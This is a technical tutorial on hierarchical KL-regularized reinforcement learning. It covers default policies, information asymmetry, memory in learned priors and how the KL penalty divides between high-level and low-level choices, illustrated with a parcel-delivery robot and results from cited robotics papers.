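# Hierarchical KL-regularized reinforcement learning with default policies at several levels

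## The KL penalty, the default policy and hierarchical policies

Hierarchical KL-regularized reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent that makes decisions at more than one level, such as choosing a route and then individual movements. During training, the agent receives rewards, and also a penalty when its behaviour departs from a reference behaviour called the default policy. The penalty depends on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The methods come from control theory and robotics. Developers of language models use the same penalty, usually with a frozen earlier copy of the model, called the reference model, as the default policy.

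### The objective

At each step t, the world is in a state s_t, and a reinforcement-learning agent takes an action a_t and receives a reward r(s_t, a_t). The history x_t consists of all states and actions up to and including s_t. A policy π gives a probability π(a|x) to each action a after each history x. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards. A trajectory τ is one complete run of states and actions. Many formulations multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. Later rewards count for less when γ is below 1.

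A robot delivering parcels in an office building stands at a fork between a left and a right corridor. Its parcel belongs in a room off the right one. The robot has to choose a corridor and then walk down it by sending commands to its joints many times a second. For now, we treat the choice of corridor as a single action and ignore the joint commands.

The default policy, π0, is a rule of the same kind as π. It may be a habit left over from earlier deliveries, a simple rule that an engineer wrote down, or a network that learns alongside π. Papers also call it the prior, the behaviour prior or the reference policy. After a history x, the divergence of the policy from the default is

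KL(π‖π0) = Σ_a π(a|x) log [π(a|x) / π0(a|x)].

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the policy's probability to the default's, weighted by the policy's probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the policy and the default agree and positive otherwise. If the default takes each corridor half the time and the robot always turns right, the divergence is log 2, about 0.69 nats. If the default turns right only once in a hundred times, the same behaviour gives a divergence of log 100, about 4.6 nats.

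The agent then maximizes

E_π [ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) − α Σ_t γ^t KL(π(·|x_t)‖π0(·|x_t)) ].

*Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019) and *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL* (Tirumala, Noh and colleagues, 2019) both start from this expression. The penalty weight α, which most language-model papers write as β, sets how much reward is subtracted per nat of divergence. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, a paper on planning in the brain, explains that only the reward remains as the weight goes to zero, and only the penalty remains as it grows without limit.

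### From single steps to whole trajectories

The penalty looks local, a charge at each step, but it also measures how far whole courses of behaviour have moved. A policy and an environment together fix the probability of every trajectory:

π(τ) = P(s_0) Π_t π(a_t|x_t) P(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t).

P stands for the environment's dynamics, which for the robot means the physics of its legs and the layout of the building. The default policy yields the same product with π0 in place of π. In the ratio of the two products each factor P occurs once above the line and once below it, and so cancels:

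log [π(τ) / π0(τ)] = Σ_t log [π(a_t|x_t) / π0(a_t|x_t)].

Averaging both sides over the trajectories that the policy produces gives

KL(π(τ)‖π0(τ)) = E_π [ Σ_t KL(π(·|x_t)‖π0(·|x_t)) ].

In practice, the penalty can be computed from the action probabilities under the two policies alone, without a model of the building. *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization* contains a similar theorem for problems in which a controller minimizes cost, showing that the step-by-step problem and the whole-trajectory problem have the same solution.

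The equality is exact only for the undiscounted sum. Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, keep the factor γ^t throughout their derivation, but when γ is below 1 the discounted penalty no longer equals the divergence between trajectory distributions, because it gives late departures from the default less weight than early ones. At γ = 0.99, a nat of divergence at step 100 adds about 37 per cent as much to the penalty as a nat at the start. The penalty is averaged over the policy's trajectories, not the default's, so how the default would behave in a corridor that the robot no longer enters has no effect on it.

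### The optimal policy

For a fixed default policy the best response has a closed form. Let V(x) be the highest penalized return that the agent can expect from history x onwards, and let Q(x,a) be the same quantity once it has committed itself to action a, before subtracting the penalty for that step. Then, as Tirumala and colleagues set out in 2019,

Q(x,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(x′)],

V(x) = α log Σ_a π0(a|x) exp(Q(x,a)/α),

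and the optimal policy is

p(a|x) = π0(a|x) exp(Q(x,a)/α) / Σ_b π0(b|x) exp(Q(x,b)/α),

where x′ is the next history. In words: take the default's probabilities, multiply each by the exponential of the action's value over α, and rescale so that they sum to one.

The proof takes one substitution. Rearranging the last formula gives Q(x,a) + α log π0(a|x) = V(x) + α log p(a|x), and so for any policy π

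E_π[Q] − α KL(π‖π0) = V − α KL(π‖p).

V does not depend on π, and a divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is largest when π equals p.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for taking the right corridor and 0 for taking the left, and α is 0.5. Since the episode ends there, Q is just the reward. Before normalization, the default policy's probability for the right corridor is multiplied by exp(2), about 7.39, and its probability for the left corridor by 1.

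| Default's probability of turning right | Optimal probability of turning right | Divergence (nats) | Expected reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the default policy turns left and right equally often, the optimal robot mostly goes where the reward is. If the default turns right only once in a hundred times, the optimal robot still turns left 93% of the time, even though the reward is known to be on the right. Always turning right would incur a penalty of 0.5 × 4.6 = 2.3 for a reward of 1. The weight α would have to fall to about 0.22 before the optimal robot turned right half the time.

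The divergence in the third column is small in the third row because the default gives the rewarded action so little probability that the KL penalty almost rules it out, and the policy has stayed close to the default. A low KL at the end of training can therefore mean either that the default already did the task well or that it stopped the agent from learning the task.

### Zeros and uniform defaults

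The last row of the table covers the case where π0(a|x) is zero. The log-ratio is then infinite for any policy that takes a, and the closed form multiplies zero by a finite number, so the action's probability stays zero however large the reward. Tirumala and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper that the agent never samples a trajectory that the default rules out, so it never learns what reward that trajectory would have earned. Early work in control theory used this property deliberately to exclude physically impossible transitions.

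Neural networks rarely output a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the penalty is large but finite. If the default gives an action a one-in-a-million probability, a policy that always takes that action incurs a penalty of 13.8 nats. The penalty is small when a policy drops actions that the default uses often. Dropping one of two equally likely actions, as in the first corridor example, incurs a penalty of 0.69 nats.

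A uniform default is the other extreme, since it has no preferences among actions. If π0 gives each of N actions the probability 1/N, the divergence becomes log N − H(π), where H(π) = −Σ_a π(a|x) log π(a|x) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. The log N term can be dropped because it doesn't depend on the policy, at least when episodes have a fixed length. The objective is then reward plus α times entropy, which is widely used and known as entropy-regularized or maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The entropy term helps exploration by keeping the agent from settling too early on one way of acting. Galashov and colleagues accept this reasoning but find a uniform default hard to justify when the action space is large. For example, uniformly random joint commands make a humanoid body twitch, so a policy that has to make it walk gains little from staying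 close to them.

### Two levels of choice

So far the corridor has counted as one action. In reality the robot decides on a corridor and then issues thousands of joint commands. A hierarchical policy makes this explicit by splitting π in two:

π(z, a|x) = π^H(z|x) π^L(a|z, x).

The high-level policy π^H chooses z, and the low-level policy π^L chooses the primitive action a given z. The default policy can have the same two parts, π0^H and π0^L. For the robot, z specifies the corridor and a is a set of joint commands.

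In general, z is called a latent action. It is internal to the agent, and the building reacts only to the joints. It may be a label such as "right corridor" or a vector of numbers with no obvious meaning to a person. The agent may draw a new one at every step, after a set number of steps, or once per episode. In Tirumala and colleagues' 2019 version, the hope is that the high level can deal with the task using little information about motors, while the low level turns its decisions into movement using little information about the task.

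Options and sub-goals are two forms that z can take. An option is a skill that, once chosen, runs until a termination rule ends it. For example, "take the right corridor" is an option if the robot keeps to it until it reaches the door at the far end, and only then chooses again. Tirumala and colleagues (2020) fit options into the general scheme by having z hold the index of the current skill and a yes-or-no variable for whether to stop. As long as that variable is no, the index carries over to the next step.

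A sub-goal is a z that specifies a state for the low-level policy to reach, such as the position of that far door. The low-level policy typically gets an internal reward that rises as the robot gets closer to that state, regardless of the parcel's final destination. Unlike an option, which specifies how to behave and when to stop, a sub-goal leaves open how the robot gets there.

Latent actions also let a default policy represent alternatives. Tirumala and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must steer left (−1) or right (+1) depending on a light that the default policy does not observe. A default policy that uses a single bell curve has to cover both values, so it centres on 0, which is never correct. One that first draws "left" or "right" and then steers can put its probability on both −1 and +1. The same paper reports that flat networks with a memory also learn to model long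 sequences of movements, so hierarchy is not the only way to get structured behaviour.

### Origins

The KL penalty predates its use with deep networks. In the mid-2000s, Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* studied a controller that rescales the probabilities of the next state instead of picking actions, at a cost equal to the KL divergence from the system's uncontrolled dynamics. Todorov interpreted this cost as the controller's expected payment in a scheme where it sets a price for every possible next state before each transition, then pays the price of the state that occurs, or collects it if the price is negative.

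Todorov chose the KL cost for computational reasons. The Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of its successors, normally requires a search over controls. The KL cost and an exponential change of variable make the equation linear, so an eigenvector routine can solve it. Todorov's penalty applies to next states rather than actions, but the two kinds of penalty are equal when each action has its own certain next state, as in a simple maze.

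Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, applied the divergence to whole trajectories instead of single transitions. The optimal distribution over trajectories is then the uncontrolled one times the exponential of minus the total state cost, again rescaled to sum to one. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the default as the prior, the exponentiated reward (negative cost) as the likelihood and the optimal behaviour as the posterior, which is why the approach is called control as inference. In one example, a tower of four blocks has to move to the opposite place on a ring of four places. The solution gives equal probability to starting left and starting right, whereas a conventional planner would pick one.

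The whole-trajectory formula assumes a controller that can set the transition probabilities. Suppose the room off the right corridor is open on half of all days, at random. The expected reward for going there is 0.5, and Q uses this value. Reweighting entire trajectories at α = 0.5 would give the corridor a value of 0.72, because the formula shifts probability towards days when the door is open, which the policy cannot do by choosing a corridor. For an ordinary policy, the exponential therefore applies only to its actions, and Q takes a plain average over the environment's transitions.

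For years, such work typically used a hand-picked uniform distribution as the default policy. In *Distral*, Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017) learned the default instead. They trained one policy per task and fitted a single shared default to all of them, so that the penalty could transfer what was learned on one task to the others. They also added an entropy bonus, because with a single task the default becomes equal to the policy, and the divergence falls to zero and no longer constrains the agent. On three-dimensional navigation tasks, the method learned faster and more stably than standard multitask training.

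Galashov and colleagues then withheld part of the agent's information from the learned default so that the default could not copy the policy outright. In 2019, Tirumala and colleagues gave both the policy and the default a high and a low level, with a penalty term for each level. In 2020, they connected the result to older work on options and sub-goals.

With two levels, whoever trains the agent must choose where to apply the KL penalty. The choice affects which behaviours are anchored, meaning that the penalty discourages changes to them. Penalizing the robot's choice of corridor anchors its route but leaves its gait free to change. Penalizing its joint commands anchors its gait, and perhaps its route too, since turning right takes different joint commands from turning left.

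## What the default policy is allowed to see and remember

As with Distral on a single task, a default policy that learns alongside the agent can become a copy of the agent's policy. The default appears in the objective only through the KL penalty, so the best default for a given policy is the one that minimizes this penalty. If the default receives everything the policy receives, the best default is the policy itself, and the penalty vanishes. A default that is frozen during training doesn't have this problem.

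In practice a learned default lags slightly behind the policy, so the penalty still discourages sudden changes. Galashov and colleagues tested how much this helps on a simulated four-legged robot that walks to a target, which moves to a new location each time the robot reaches it. Penalizing departures from an older copy of the policy, refreshed every 100 steps, worked better than entropy regularization. A learned default that received only the state of the robot's own body worked better still.

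Researchers call withholding information from the default policy *information asymmetry*. For the delivery robot, the obvious choice is to withhold the parcel's label. If the default receives only the joint angles and the camera image, it can learn how the robot walks and where the corridors are, but not which corridor to take for today's parcel.

### An average over the hidden information

Split the history x into x^D, the part that the default receives, and x^G, the part withheld from it. The letters stand for "default" and "goal", although the hidden part can be anything. As Galashov and colleagues show, the best default for a given policy is the policy's average over the hidden part:

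π̄(a|x^D) = Σ_{x^G} p(x^G|x^D) π(a|x^G, x^D).

Here p(x^G|x^D) is the frequency of each hidden value x^G among the histories that the policy produces with visible part x^D. With a discount factor, later steps get less weight in this average. If the robot always delivers correctly, the best default turns right as often as parcels go right, which is half the time for an even split and nine times in ten if nine parcels in ten go right.

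To see why the average is best, split the expected log-ratio in two:

E[log π(a|x^G, x^D)/π0(a|x^D)] = E[log π(a|x^G, x^D)/π̄(a|x^D)] + E[log π̄(a|x^D)/π0(a|x^D)].

For a given x^D, the policy's actions follow π̄ once we pool them over the hidden values. The last term is therefore an average of KL(π̄‖π0), which is never negative and is zero only when π0 equals π̄. The term before it doesn't contain π0 at all. It is the conditional mutual information I(x^G; a|x^D), which measures how much an observer who already knows x^D could learn about the hidden information from the action. So at each step

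average penalty = α [ I(x^G; a|x^D) + average KL(π̄‖π0) ].

Suppose that nine parcels in ten go right, the robot always delivers correctly, and the default turns each way half the time. The divergence at the fork is 0.693 nats per delivery. Of this, 0.325 is mutual information, and 0.368 is the gap between the even default and the nine-to-one average. Learning a default that matches this average removes the gap but leaves the 0.325. The remaining penalty is larger for rare goals, at 2.30 nats for a delivery to the left and 0.11 for one to the right.

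Because the gap is never negative, the KL penalty is an upper bound on α times the mutual information. Galashov and colleagues use this bound to connect the method to the information bottleneck, a technique that limits how much information about one variable passes into another. A bottleneck objective is the reward minus α times the mutual information. The KL-regularized objective subtracts at least as much from the reward, so maximizing it raises a lower bound on the bottleneck objective.

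With a learned default, the penalty therefore discourages the agent from using information that the default doesn't receive. Reacting to anything in x^D incurs no penalty once the default has learned the reaction. For example, a robot can step around a chair without a lasting penalty if the default receives the camera image, but not if it receives only the joint angles.

The penalty also doesn't favour any particular behaviour in advance. If the robot starts using a new gait for every parcel, the default learns it and the penalty disappears again. A gait that varied with the label would keep incurring a penalty. The penalty therefore pushes the policy to act similarly in situations that differ only in what is hidden from the default. Tirumala and colleagues suggest in their 2020 paper that this may help an agent cope with goals it never met in training.

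This assumes that the default can represent the average. If it can't, as when a single bell curve has to cover both left and right, the mismatch adds to the penalty even when the default has learned all it can. On a task of pushing a box to a target, Tirumala and colleagues measured an average divergence of 11.35 for a flat bell-curve default and 2.64 for a default with latent actions. The two agents were trained separately, so their policies differ as well as their defaults, but plots of the actions showed the flat default spreading its probability across several peaks.

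### Hidden tasks and inferred tasks

In Distral, the hidden information is the identity of the task. Teh and colleagues describe the shared default as the centroid of the n task policies, because the term that pulls it towards them is zero when

π0(a|s) = (1/n) Σ_i π_i(a|s).

This is a plain average, in which every task has the same weight in every state. For a default that receives the whole history apart from the task, Tirumala and colleagues derive a weighted one:

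π0(a|x) = Σ_w p(w|x) π_w(a|x),

where w is the task, π_w is the policy for that task, and p(w|x) is the probability of the task given what has happened so far. The weights matter in places that only some tasks lead to. Halfway down the right corridor, the plain average still gives half its weight to the policy for left-hand parcels, whatever that policy would do in a corridor it never enters. The weighted average gives it almost none. The result is the same distribution of trajectories as picking a task at random and running the policy for that task.

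A default with access to the history can infer much of the goal from the agent's past actions. Suppose the building has three forks that look alike, half the parcels belong on each side, and the label requires the same turn at every fork. A default that receives only the current camera image gives each turn a probability of one half, so the divergence over the delivery is 3 × 0.693 = 2.08 nats. If the default also remembers the first turn, it can predict the other two, and the divergence falls to 0.69 nats.

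The same reasoning limits the penalty over a whole episode. If the tasks differ only in their rewards, and the default sees everything except the task and has learned the exact average, the undiscounted divergences add up to the mutual information between the task and the trajectory. With n equally likely tasks, this is at most log n. For a robot choosing among a hundred equally likely destinations, the total penalty is at most 4.6 nats, even if the robot issues thousands of joint commands on the way. This limit doesn't apply to a default without memory, because the penalty can count the same hidden information again at every step.

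### What defaults learn from different inputs

Galashov and colleagues tested learned default policies on three simulated bodies: a jumping ball, a quadruped and a humanoid with 21 actuators. Some defaults received only proprioception, meaning the body's sense of its own joints. Others also received some or all of the task information. The proprioceptive default gave the largest gains on most tasks with sparse rewards and a complex body. When the reward gave constant guidance, or the body was simple, a learned default had little or no effect. The researchers suggest that a simple body leaves little structure for a default to capture.

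They also reused trained defaults on a new task, in which the quadruped had to push a box to one target and then walk to another. A proprioceptive default from a walking task helped, one from a box-pushing task helped more, and a box-pushing default that also received the box's position helped most.

Even a default with no inputs can be useful. In a set of 30 three-dimensional game-like environments, the same researchers gave the agent 648 possible actions, each a combination of movements along seven axes. One default was a learned list of 648 probabilities, the same in every situation. It gave moving forward a probability of about 70 per cent and moving backward 10 per cent. It also favoured turning right, which in an unfamiliar maze amounts to following the wall. Agents with this default outperformed agents with a uniform one, as did agents whose default received only the current frame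 and the last action, or only past actions. The gains disappeared when the researchers went back to the smaller action set that people had designed for these environments, so most of the benefit had come from learning which actions were worth trying.

Tirumala and colleagues examined the effect of the inputs more closely on a task where a simulated four-legged "ant" has to push a box to one place and then walk to another. Each part earns a reward of 10, and completing both earns a further 50. The positions of the ant, the box and the two targets change with every episode. Agents often learn the easier part, walking to the target, and never discover the reward for moving the box.

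The researchers trained defaults with different inputs and then let each one control the ant by itself, which shows directly what it had absorbed:

| Information given to the default | Behaviour when the default runs alone |
|---|---|
| Proprioception only | The ant wanders around without any direction |
| Proprioception and the position of the box | The ant goes to the box and pushes it about |
| Proprioception and the positions of the targets | The ant walks towards the targets |

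The agent whose default policy received information about the box learned fastest, because the default kept drawing it back to the box, where it found reward it might otherwise have missed. Defaults with partial information also did better than a default with full information. But the ranking depends on the task. The researchers point out that if touching the box carried a penalty, a default that had learned to walk to the targets might work better. On three further tasks, defaults with partial information again beat those with full information, and the proprioceptive default tended to do best when the task was only to move around. The published curves average five runs with the best settings the researchers found for each method.

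When a humanoid is trained to walk to a series of targets, the penalty is highest when it has to turn toward a new one. Its default policy receives proprioception but not the target, and when run alone, it walks forward in various directions with an occasional sharp turn. While the trained humanoid is on its way to a target, its policy nearly matches the default, so the divergence is low. The divergence jumps when the humanoid reaches the target and a new one appears, then drops once it has settled into its new direction. Galashov and colleagues' quadruped produced similar spikes near its targets, where it had to stop and turn. We would expect this from the information bound, because the hidden target affects the joint commands mainly during turns, and walking is otherwise much the same wherever the target lies.

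### Remembering a sequence of targets

The ant and humanoid examples show the effect of withholding parts of the current state. Tirumala and colleagues also varied whether the default policy had a memory. In their sequential navigation task, an agent visits a series of targets, and the probability of each next target depends on the previous two. During training, the agent receives the identity of the next target, but the default does not. Some defaults were feedforward networks, which use only their current input, while others contained an LSTM, a network that carries information forward from step to step.

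After training, the researchers ran the defaults alone on a harder version of the task. The agent had to visit four targets in a fixed order, with no cue about which came next. It received a reward of 10 for each correct visit and 50 for finishing. The order was relatively likely under the rule that had generated the training sequences. The last column below gives the divergence between each default's order of visits and that rule.

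| Default policy | Average return | Divergence from the true order |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, with memory | 82.00 | 0.191 |
| Hierarchical, with memory | 81.28 | 0.262 |
| Hierarchical, without memory | 43.82 | 0.760 |
| Flat, without memory | 33.94 | 0.762 |

Memory accounts for nearly all of the difference. Splitting the default into two levels added about ten points when it had no memory and nothing when it had memory. The memoryless defaults received the last visited target's number, but they could not reproduce the training rule from that alone because it depended on the last two targets. The flat memoryless default learned to move from target to target, choosing each about equally often.

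In the flat version of the experiment, new agents also learned the fixed order faster with the LSTM default than with the memoryless one. The researchers copied the default's weights into each new policy at the start, so this result combines a head start with the effect of the penalty. On the original training task, both kinds of default sped up learning. Among the hierarchical defaults, the memoryless one had a slight advantage there, perhaps because a simpler default is quicker to learn. With the ant in place of the simple point-like body, defaults with memory again led to faster learning, but hierarchy gave no advantage, and the researchers could not explain why.

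### Why more inputs can hurt on new tasks

Memory helps a default policy, but Salter, Hartikainen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Priors, Hierarchy, and Information Asymmetry for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* that giving the default the entire history except the goal can backfire on tasks it was not trained on. They describe a trade-off between expressivity, meaning how much of the policy's behaviour the default can capture, and transferability, meaning how well the default works on other tasks.

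Their first theorem concerns covariate shift, which is a change in the distribution of a network's inputs between training and use. Let b be a set of inputs and c a part of it, and let p and q be the distributions of these inputs on the old and the new tasks. Then

KL(p(b)‖q(b)) ≥ KL(p(c)‖q(c)).

The proof splits the left-hand side into KL(p(c)‖q(c)) plus the average divergence of the remaining inputs given c, which can't be negative. Adding an input therefore never reduces the shift. Suppose the robot's default policy learns in a building with white walls and is then used in one with green walls. If wall colour is among its inputs, it now receives values that were absent from its training. The change of colour makes no difference if the policy doesn't receive it. The theorem covers only the inputs, not how the network uses them. A network that received wall colour but had learned to ignore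 it would work equally well with white and green.

The second theorem is meant to cover the other side of the trade-off, that a default with more inputs can follow the policy more closely. Let the policy receive b, and compare a default that receives c with one that receives only a part of c, called d. Let e be the inputs in c that are missing from d. The printed inequality is

E_e[KL(π(·|b)‖π0(·|c))] ≤ KL(π(·|b)‖π0(·|d)),

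where b is fixed and the average runs over values of e drawn from the default's own distribution given d. This inequality points the wrong way. The default that receives only d is the average over e of the default that receives c, and the KL divergence is convex in its second argument, so the divergence from an average is at most the average of the divergences. The error enters in the appendix, where the proof applies Jensen's inequality to the logarithm in the wrong direction.

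In the parcel example, suppose the label is "right", so the policy always turns right. A default that doesn't see the label turns each way half the time, and the divergence is 0.69 nats. A default that sees the label turns the correct way 99% of the time. If we hold the policy's label at "right" but average the divergence over both labels for the default, as the printed formula does, we get half of 0.01 plus half of 4.61, or 2.31 nats. The 4.61 comes from giving the default the label "left", which doesn't match the parcel in the robot's hands.

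The claim itself is correct once the policy and the default receive the same label. With the best possible default for each set of inputs, the average divergence equals a conditional mutual information, as in the derivation above, and the chain rule for mutual information gives

I(a; b|d) = I(a; c|d) + I(a; b|c) ≥ I(a; b|c).

Extra inputs can therefore lower the smallest achievable divergence but never raise it. In the parcel example, this minimum is zero with the label and 0.69 without it. The divergences Salter and colleagues measured follow this corrected version.

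### Corridors and blocks

Their experiments test the trade-off on two tasks. In the first, an agent starts at the junction of five corridors and has to visit some of them in a given order, each time walking to the end and back. It learns from 4,000 demonstrations that cover two corridors in random order, and is then given either a new two-corridor task, with a single reward at the end, or a four-corridor task with a reward for each half-corridor. In the second task, a robot arm stacks blocks of different weights, placing lighter ones on heavier ones. The demonstrations show it stacking two blocks, and the new task is to stack all four.

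The researchers trained one hierarchical policy to imitate the demonstrations and fitted several default policies to its high-level choices. The defaults differed only in how much of the history they received, and none received the identity of the task. The researchers then froze the defaults and the low-level policy, and trained a new high-level policy on each new task. The divergences in the table were measured at the end of the imitation stage. The returns are averages over seven runs on the new tasks, where a perfect agent would score 1, 8 and 4.

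| Input to the high-level default | Divergence, corridors | Divergence, blocks | Return, two corridors | Return, four corridors | Return, four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 2.96 | 2.05 |
| One step of history | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 6.33 | 3.13 |
| Ten steps | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 4.12 | 1.25 |
| Twenty steps | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 3.79 | 1.10 |
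| Twenty steps, learned attention | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 7.03 | 3.36 |
| No learned default | – | – | 0.00 | 2.30 | 0.00 |

Among the defaults without learned attention, the divergence falls each time the history is lengthened, but returns are highest with one step of history. An agent in the middle of a corridor makes the same observation on the way in as on the way out, so the default needs the previous action to determine which way to continue. Longer histories improve the fit only slightly and expose the default to sequences unlike those in the demonstrations. This happens even on the two-corridor task, which resembles the training data, because the new high-level policy starts out random and produces histories that no demonstration contains.

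How much history is too much for the default policy depends on the task. In the corridors, ten or twenty steps were still better than the current observation alone. In block stacking, the current observation alone gave a result of 2.05, better than both longer histories.

To check whether covariate shift was responsible, Salter and colleagues repeated the transfer with a high-level policy already trained on the old tasks, so that its early behaviour would look more familiar to the default. On the two-corridor task, this raised the return by 0.28 with a twenty-step default, 0.24 with ten steps, 0.13 with one step and nothing with the current observation. In block stacking the gains, in the same order, were 0.84, 1.20, 0.22 and 0.00. The pattern broadly supports the explanation, although the one-step default in the corridors was already at 0.80 and had little room to improve. The twenty-step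 default there rose only to about 0.43, so most of the damage remained. On the four-corridor task, where rewards are more frequent, the gains showed no clear trend.

APES learns which inputs the default policy uses. The default receives all twenty steps, and a learned mask multiplies each input by a weight between 0 and 1. An extra term in the objective favors masks that concentrate on few inputs. This default fits the policy almost as closely as the unmasked twenty-step default and gives the highest return on all three tasks. APES replaces a separate search over history lengths, but it still requires tuning the strength of the extra term. Most of the benefit on these tasks came from keeping the history short, since the lead of APES over the plain one-step default is small compared with the gap between the one-step and twenty-step defaults.

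As with the humanoid, the policy departed from its default mainly where it had to make a choice. At the junction, the default spreads its probability over the corridors, and the policy has to pick one. Above the stack, the policy has to choose the next block. A default with one step of history but no latent actions scored 0.06 on the two-corridor task, since it couldn't represent several corridors at once and often left the agent standing at the junction. Applying the penalty to primitive instead of latent actions changed the result much less.

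### Defaults that receive only past actions

The learned masks put most of their weight on recent actions. In block stacking, they ignored the position of the gripper altogether. Bagatella, Christen and Hilliges (2022), in *SFP*, had meanwhile taken this idea to its limit with state-free priors. These are distributions over the next action that depend only on earlier actions:

π0(a_t | a_0, …, a_{t−1}).

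Galashov and colleagues had already included a default that sees only past actions in their game-like environments, where it did slightly worse than the other learned defaults. Bagatella and colleagues were interested in larger changes of surroundings. They describe a surveying robot that learned to move in a simple room and then has to work on a construction site. The light and the ground look different there, so a default that relies on observations receives inputs far from its training data. Useful movements are still directed and persistent, and a default can capture this from past actions alone.

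The training data therefore only has to use the same actions as the new task and contain the right kind of purposeful movement. The researchers used simple recordings, such as a robot arm reaching for random points. A default trained on a reaching task with access to the true state of the system could help an agent learn to close a window from camera images. The simplest version, which depends only on the last action, was competitive with versions that used longer histories, much like the one-step default in the corridors.

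These results bear on what a default should receive more than on the KL penalty, because Bagatella and colleagues don't penalize divergence at all. Their agent draws each action from a mixture,

a_t ~ (1 − λ_t) π(·|s_t) + λ_t π0(·|a_0, …, a_{t−1}),

where a learned function of the current state sets λ_t between 0 and 1. The default suggests actions to try, and the policy can reduce its influence wherever the suggestions stop being useful. Unlike under a KL penalty, an action to which the default gives no probability also stays available, because the policy can take it whenever λ_t is below 1.

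## How the penalty divides between high-level and low-level choices

When a policy and its default both have two levels, we can measure the divergence between them over the latent action z, over the primitive action a, or over both together. The same change in behaviour can give a large divergence by one measure and none by another, so the measure we choose determines what the penalty keeps close to the default.

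### The chain rule

The joint KL is the divergence over z and a together:

KL_joint = Σ_{z,a} π(z,a|x) log [π(z,a|x) / π0(z,a|x)].

Both probabilities are products of a high-level part and a low-level part, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum:

log [π(z,a|x) / π0(z,a|x)] = log [π^H(z|x) / π0^H(z|x)] + log [π^L(a|z,x) / π0^L(a|z,x)].

Averaging over the policy's own choices of z and a gives the chain rule:

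KL_joint = KL(π^H(z|x)‖π0^H(z|x)) + Σ_z π^H(z|x) KL(π^L(a|z,x)‖π0^L(a|z,x)).

The high-level term grows when the delivery robot chooses corridors with different frequencies from the default policy, and the low-level term grows when it walks differently from the default after choosing the same corridor.

The low-level term weights each z by the policy's own probability of choosing it, so the penalty keeps only the skills that the policy still uses close to their defaults. If the robot stops choosing the left corridor, for example, the skill for walking down it drops out of the sum, and training can then change that skill without penalty.

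The two terms can also occur at different rates. In an appendix to their 2019 paper, Tirumala and colleagues consider an agent that draws a new latent action once every p steps, with the high-level term applied only at those steps. Suppose the robot chooses a corridor once and then issues a thousand joint commands. Always choosing one of two corridors that are equally likely under the default policy adds 0.69 nats to the divergence for the whole delivery. A slight change of gait that adds 0.01 nats per command adds 10 nats in total. With the same penalty weight at both levels, the penalty would constrain the gait far more than the route.

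### The divergence over actions alone

The building reacts to the robot's joints and not to z, so it also makes sense to average out z and compare what remains. The policy's probability of an action is then

π(a|x) = Σ_z π^H(z|x) π^L(a|z,x),

and the default's is the same sum with its own two parts. The divergence between these two distributions is the action KL.

To relate it to the joint KL, factor the joint distribution in the other order, as π(z,a|x) = π(a|x) π(z|a,x). The factor π(z|a,x) is the posterior over z, meaning the probability that z was the latent action, given that the agent took action a. The same steps as before now give

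KL_joint = KL(π(a|x)‖π0(a|x)) + Σ_a π(a|x) KL(π(z|a,x)‖π0(z|a,x)).

The last term can't be negative because it is an average of divergences, so the action KL is at most the joint KL. Tirumala and colleagues prove the bound this way in their 2019 and 2020 papers.

The penalty on both levels together exceeds the penalty on actions alone by the average divergence between the policy's and the default's posteriors over the latent action z, given the action. This gap is zero if the posteriors match. They always match when each action can come from only one latent action, because both posteriors are then certain. For example, if the "left" skill only turns left and the "right" skill only turns right, the two penalties are equal.

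The bound is a case of the data-processing inequality. Applying the same operation, even a random one, to two distributions can't increase the divergence between them. Here the operation discards the latent action z. The covariate-shift theorem of Salter and colleagues uses the same inequality, but the operation discards inputs instead.

The inequality has a further use when the policy and the default share one low-level policy, so that the low-level term is zero. Both then turn z into an action by the same random operation, and the action KL is at most the high-level KL. In their 2020 paper, Tirumala and colleagues combine this with the bound on mutual information from the previous section. If only the high-level policy receives the hidden information x^G, then at each step, on average over the hidden values,

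I(x^G; a|x^D) ≤ KL(π^H(z|x)‖π0^H(z|x^D)).

In the robot's case, the low-level policy doesn't receive the parcel's label, so any information about the label in the joint commands has come through z. The high-level KL limits how much information can pass this way. Tirumala and colleagues describe it as a penalty on each bit that the high level sends to the low level, which encourages the low level to do as much as possible by itself.

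### Why implementations penalize the joint KL

The action KL is the quantity in the original objective, and it doesn't depend on anything inside the agent. It is hard to compute because log π(a|x) is the logarithm of a sum over every possible z. When z is a vector of real numbers, the sum becomes an integral, which generally has no closed form for neural networks.

Sampling only partly solves this. We could draw several fresh latent actions, average π^L(a|z,x) over them and take the logarithm. The average is unbiased, but its logarithm is too low in expectation because the logarithm is concave. This bias lowers the estimated penalty when it occurs in the policy's term and raises it when it occurs in the default's term.

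The joint KL avoids the problem because it contains no sum inside a logarithm. At each step, the algorithm in the 2019 paper draws one z from the high-level policy and adds the divergence between the two high-level distributions to the divergence between the two low-level distributions at that z. If all four distributions are Gaussian, both divergences have simple formulas. The default policy is also easy to train, since supervised learning can fit each of its levels to the corresponding level of the policy.

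The joint KL is never smaller than the action KL, so reward minus the joint penalty is a lower bound on reward minus the action penalty. Training maximizes this lower bound for convenience, although the bound is loose by the gap derived above.

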